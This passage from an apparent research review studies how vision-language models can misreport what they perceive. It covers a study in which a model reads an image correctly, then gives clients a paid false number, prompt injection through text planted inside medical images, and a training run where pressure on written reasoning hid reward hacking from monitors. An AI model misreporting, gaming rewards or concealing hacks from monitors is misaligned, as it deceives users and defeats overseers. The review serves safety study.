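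Seeing can thus be separated from reasoning without insulation, but insulation makes the result easier to interpret. If a context-blind witness reports a clip that isn't there, the work order can't be the cause, so the engineer can look for a fault in the encoder, a learned prior, or a misleading question. If the witness is right and the final answer is wrong, the fault lies with the arbiter. The engineer still needs photographs with known contents to tell whether the witness or the arbiter was right, and the blindfolded test also requires a known correct answer.

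It is less clear how much dividing a system into stages helps people. Crowd workers preferred Park and colleagues' staged explanations to ordinary step-by-step ones 61.8 per cent of the time. On a five-point scale, the staged explanations scored 0.48 points higher for logical coherence but only 0.23 higher for faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the stages let people see where reasoning went wrong, but the workers gave opinions and did not have to find errors. The researchers also warn that if the first stage is wrong, structure makes the later inferences "more legible rather than more correct".

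### A correct reading followed by a false report

All these checks assume that the model reports what it has read in the image. *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) tested this assumption with pictures of a red circle above a numbered line. A model had to tell a client the circle's position, and the client would move to exactly the number the model gave. The prompt offered a simulated payment, which was highest either for the true position or for a number three units to one side of it. In some trials the model saw the picture, and in others the prompt stated the true position in words.

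Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open-weight model, read the position correctly in all 120 pictures when Hasani Balyani asked only for the position, and reported it correctly to the client in all 120 when the payment rewarded accuracy. The table shows how many times out of 120 it reported the highest-paying false number when the payment rewarded a false report.

| What the prompt contained | From the picture | From text |
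|---|---|---|
| The payment only | 87 | 120 |
| The payment, and a statement that the client wants the truth | 116 | 120 |
| The payment, and a request to write down the reading first | 117 | 120 |

Only 20 of the 33 other reports in the first condition gave the true position, and the remaining 13 gave some other wrong number. The model's failure to give the paid answer from pictures therefore looks more like unreliability than honesty. An auditor who checked only the average error could miss the difference between pictures and text. In a pilot study, reports moved towards the paid answer by an average of 2.7 units with pictures and 3.0 with text, but the model gave exactly the paid number in 68 per cent of trials with pictures and 100 per cent with text.

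The last row of the table matters most for a look-first system. The model wrote the correct position in all 120 responses and then gave the client a different number in 117 of them. Perceiving the position accurately and writing it down did not make the report truthful, but anyone who received both numbers would have noticed the difference. The factory should therefore send the witness's description directly to the supervisor, not only to an arbiter that decides what to pass on.

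Insulation can remove some incentives. The payment in this experiment was a sentence in the prompt, so a witness that never received the sentence would have no stated reason to distort its reading. The arbiter might still have one if, for instance, a company told it to keep the number of rejected housings low. Withholding text also wouldn't remove an incentive that the model had learned in training.

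Small changes in wording had large effects on Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Hasani Balyani phrased the payment in five ways, and the number of false reports the model made from text ranged from 7 to 120. A larger version of the model gave the paid number every time, under every wording and whether or not it had to read a picture. So a supervisor who finds that a model tells the truth under one set of instructions can't assume that it will under another.

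The experiment covered four small open models, invented payments and one visual skill. Two of the models often misread the pictures, which makes their results harder to interpret. Hasani Balyani does not claim that any of the models intended to deceive. The results still show that a model that can read an image correctly may report it incorrectly.

### Words inside the picture

A perception system insulated from the conversation can't see a false work order there, but it can still read a label or a handwritten note in the photograph, so language can still influence its output. In Rahimiakbar and colleagues' experiment, a misleading mark on the image was enough to cause wrong answers in most scenes.

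Someone can exploit this deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model will process so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) examines such attacks in medical images, and *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examines them in systems that advise surgeons.

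Testers can measure how much insulation would reduce this risk by testing words in the picture separately from words outside it. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) used separate conditions of this kind to test Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. Each image appeared unaltered, with a false diagnosis in the picture, with a false diagnosis in the accompanying metadata, and with both. A model given only the pixels would not receive the false metadata, but it would still receive the false diagnosis in the picture.

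The witness has to read some writing, because inspectors need serial numbers and gauge readings, but the factory can limit what the witness passes on. If the witness may answer only "present", "absent" or "unclear" for each place on a fixed list, words in the photograph might still cause a wrong entry, but they can't reach the arbiter as instructions. If the witness describes the photograph freely, it may copy those words into its description, where the arbiter could mistake them for a command. When the factory needs the wording of a label, the witness can put it in a separate field for text found in the image, and the arbiter can treat everything in that field as evidence about the label.

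Such restrictions also make the record less informative. If the perception system can output only "absent", it can't record the straight edge that would have revealed a black clip. The factory has to decide which places need a full description and which need only a choice from a list.

Asking a model to ignore text it has already read offers much weaker protection than withholding the text. Park and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on requests it should have refused. They told it to describe the picture "as if you had not read the instruction", then interpret the request and judge whether it was safe. When a harmful request came with a harmless picture, the model failed to refuse 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.3 per cent under ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

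Most of this improvement must have come from something other than separate perception. Removing the description stage and keeping the other two raised the failure rate only to 15.6 per cent. Removing the interpretation stage instead lowered it to 13.6 per cent, although the model then refused more of the safe requests. The model may have benefited mainly from having to judge the request explicitly.

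Separate instructions also don't reliably keep interpretation out of a description. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write examples for training other models, and rejected any whose description contained words about mental states, such as "angry" or "wants". About a fifth of the examples failed the checks on the first attempt, more than half of them because of such words. GPT-5.2 had the correct answer as it wrote, which may have made these words more likely. The filter could catch a sentence saying that someone looked angry, but it couldn't detect whether the story had affected the rest of the description.

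### Training against the record

Once supervisors rely on a written record, developers may want to train models to produce better ones, which can make the record less informative. The clearest evidence comes from a training run in which this happened to models' written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

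Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. By the end, the model used 61 per cent fewer hacking-related terms, but signs of hacking in its solutions had risen by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

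Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased as much as the signs of them did. At first, 89 hacks would be mentioned in the model's reasoning. By the end, there would be 126 hacks, and 80 would be mentioned. A monitor that counted only mentioned hacks would record a slight improvement, from 89 to 80, while the number it missed rose from 11 to 46.

Describing a photograph differs from reasoning about a task, so the comparison is only an analogy. But a factory could create similar pressure without meaning to. Suppose it penalises the witness whenever a description leads to a second inspection that finds nothing wrong. The witness might learn to look more carefully, or to stop mentioning doubtful edges and dark patches. Either change would reduce the number of unnecessary inspections, so the factory couldn't tell from that number alone which one had happened.

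Rewarding a useful record carries risks too. Under Wang, Xu and colleagues' method, a model could earn the reward by writing a guessed answer into its visual account, since the blindfolded model would then repeat it. The method also penalises long accounts, which discourages padding but may lead models to leave out details that a later investigator would want. When the researchers used a language model to grade final answers without a fixed procedure, the model in training learned to exploit the grader.

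Wang, Guan and colleagues avoided this pressure by leaving the model that solves the problems untrained. If a developer trained that model on their scores, it could benefit from declaring that a doubtful step didn't depend on the image, because the method would then leave the step's score unchanged. The rate of undeclared steps, which was low in their audit, might rise with such training.

A developer can reduce these risks by training the witness only on photographs whose contents people have already established, and by scoring each description against those contents. The score should not depend on what the arbiter concludes from a description or what it costs the factory. The developer should also keep some photographs out of training and have people compare the witness's descriptions of them before and after each update. If descriptions of the same photographs grow shorter or stop mentioning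 doubts, the record is losing information.
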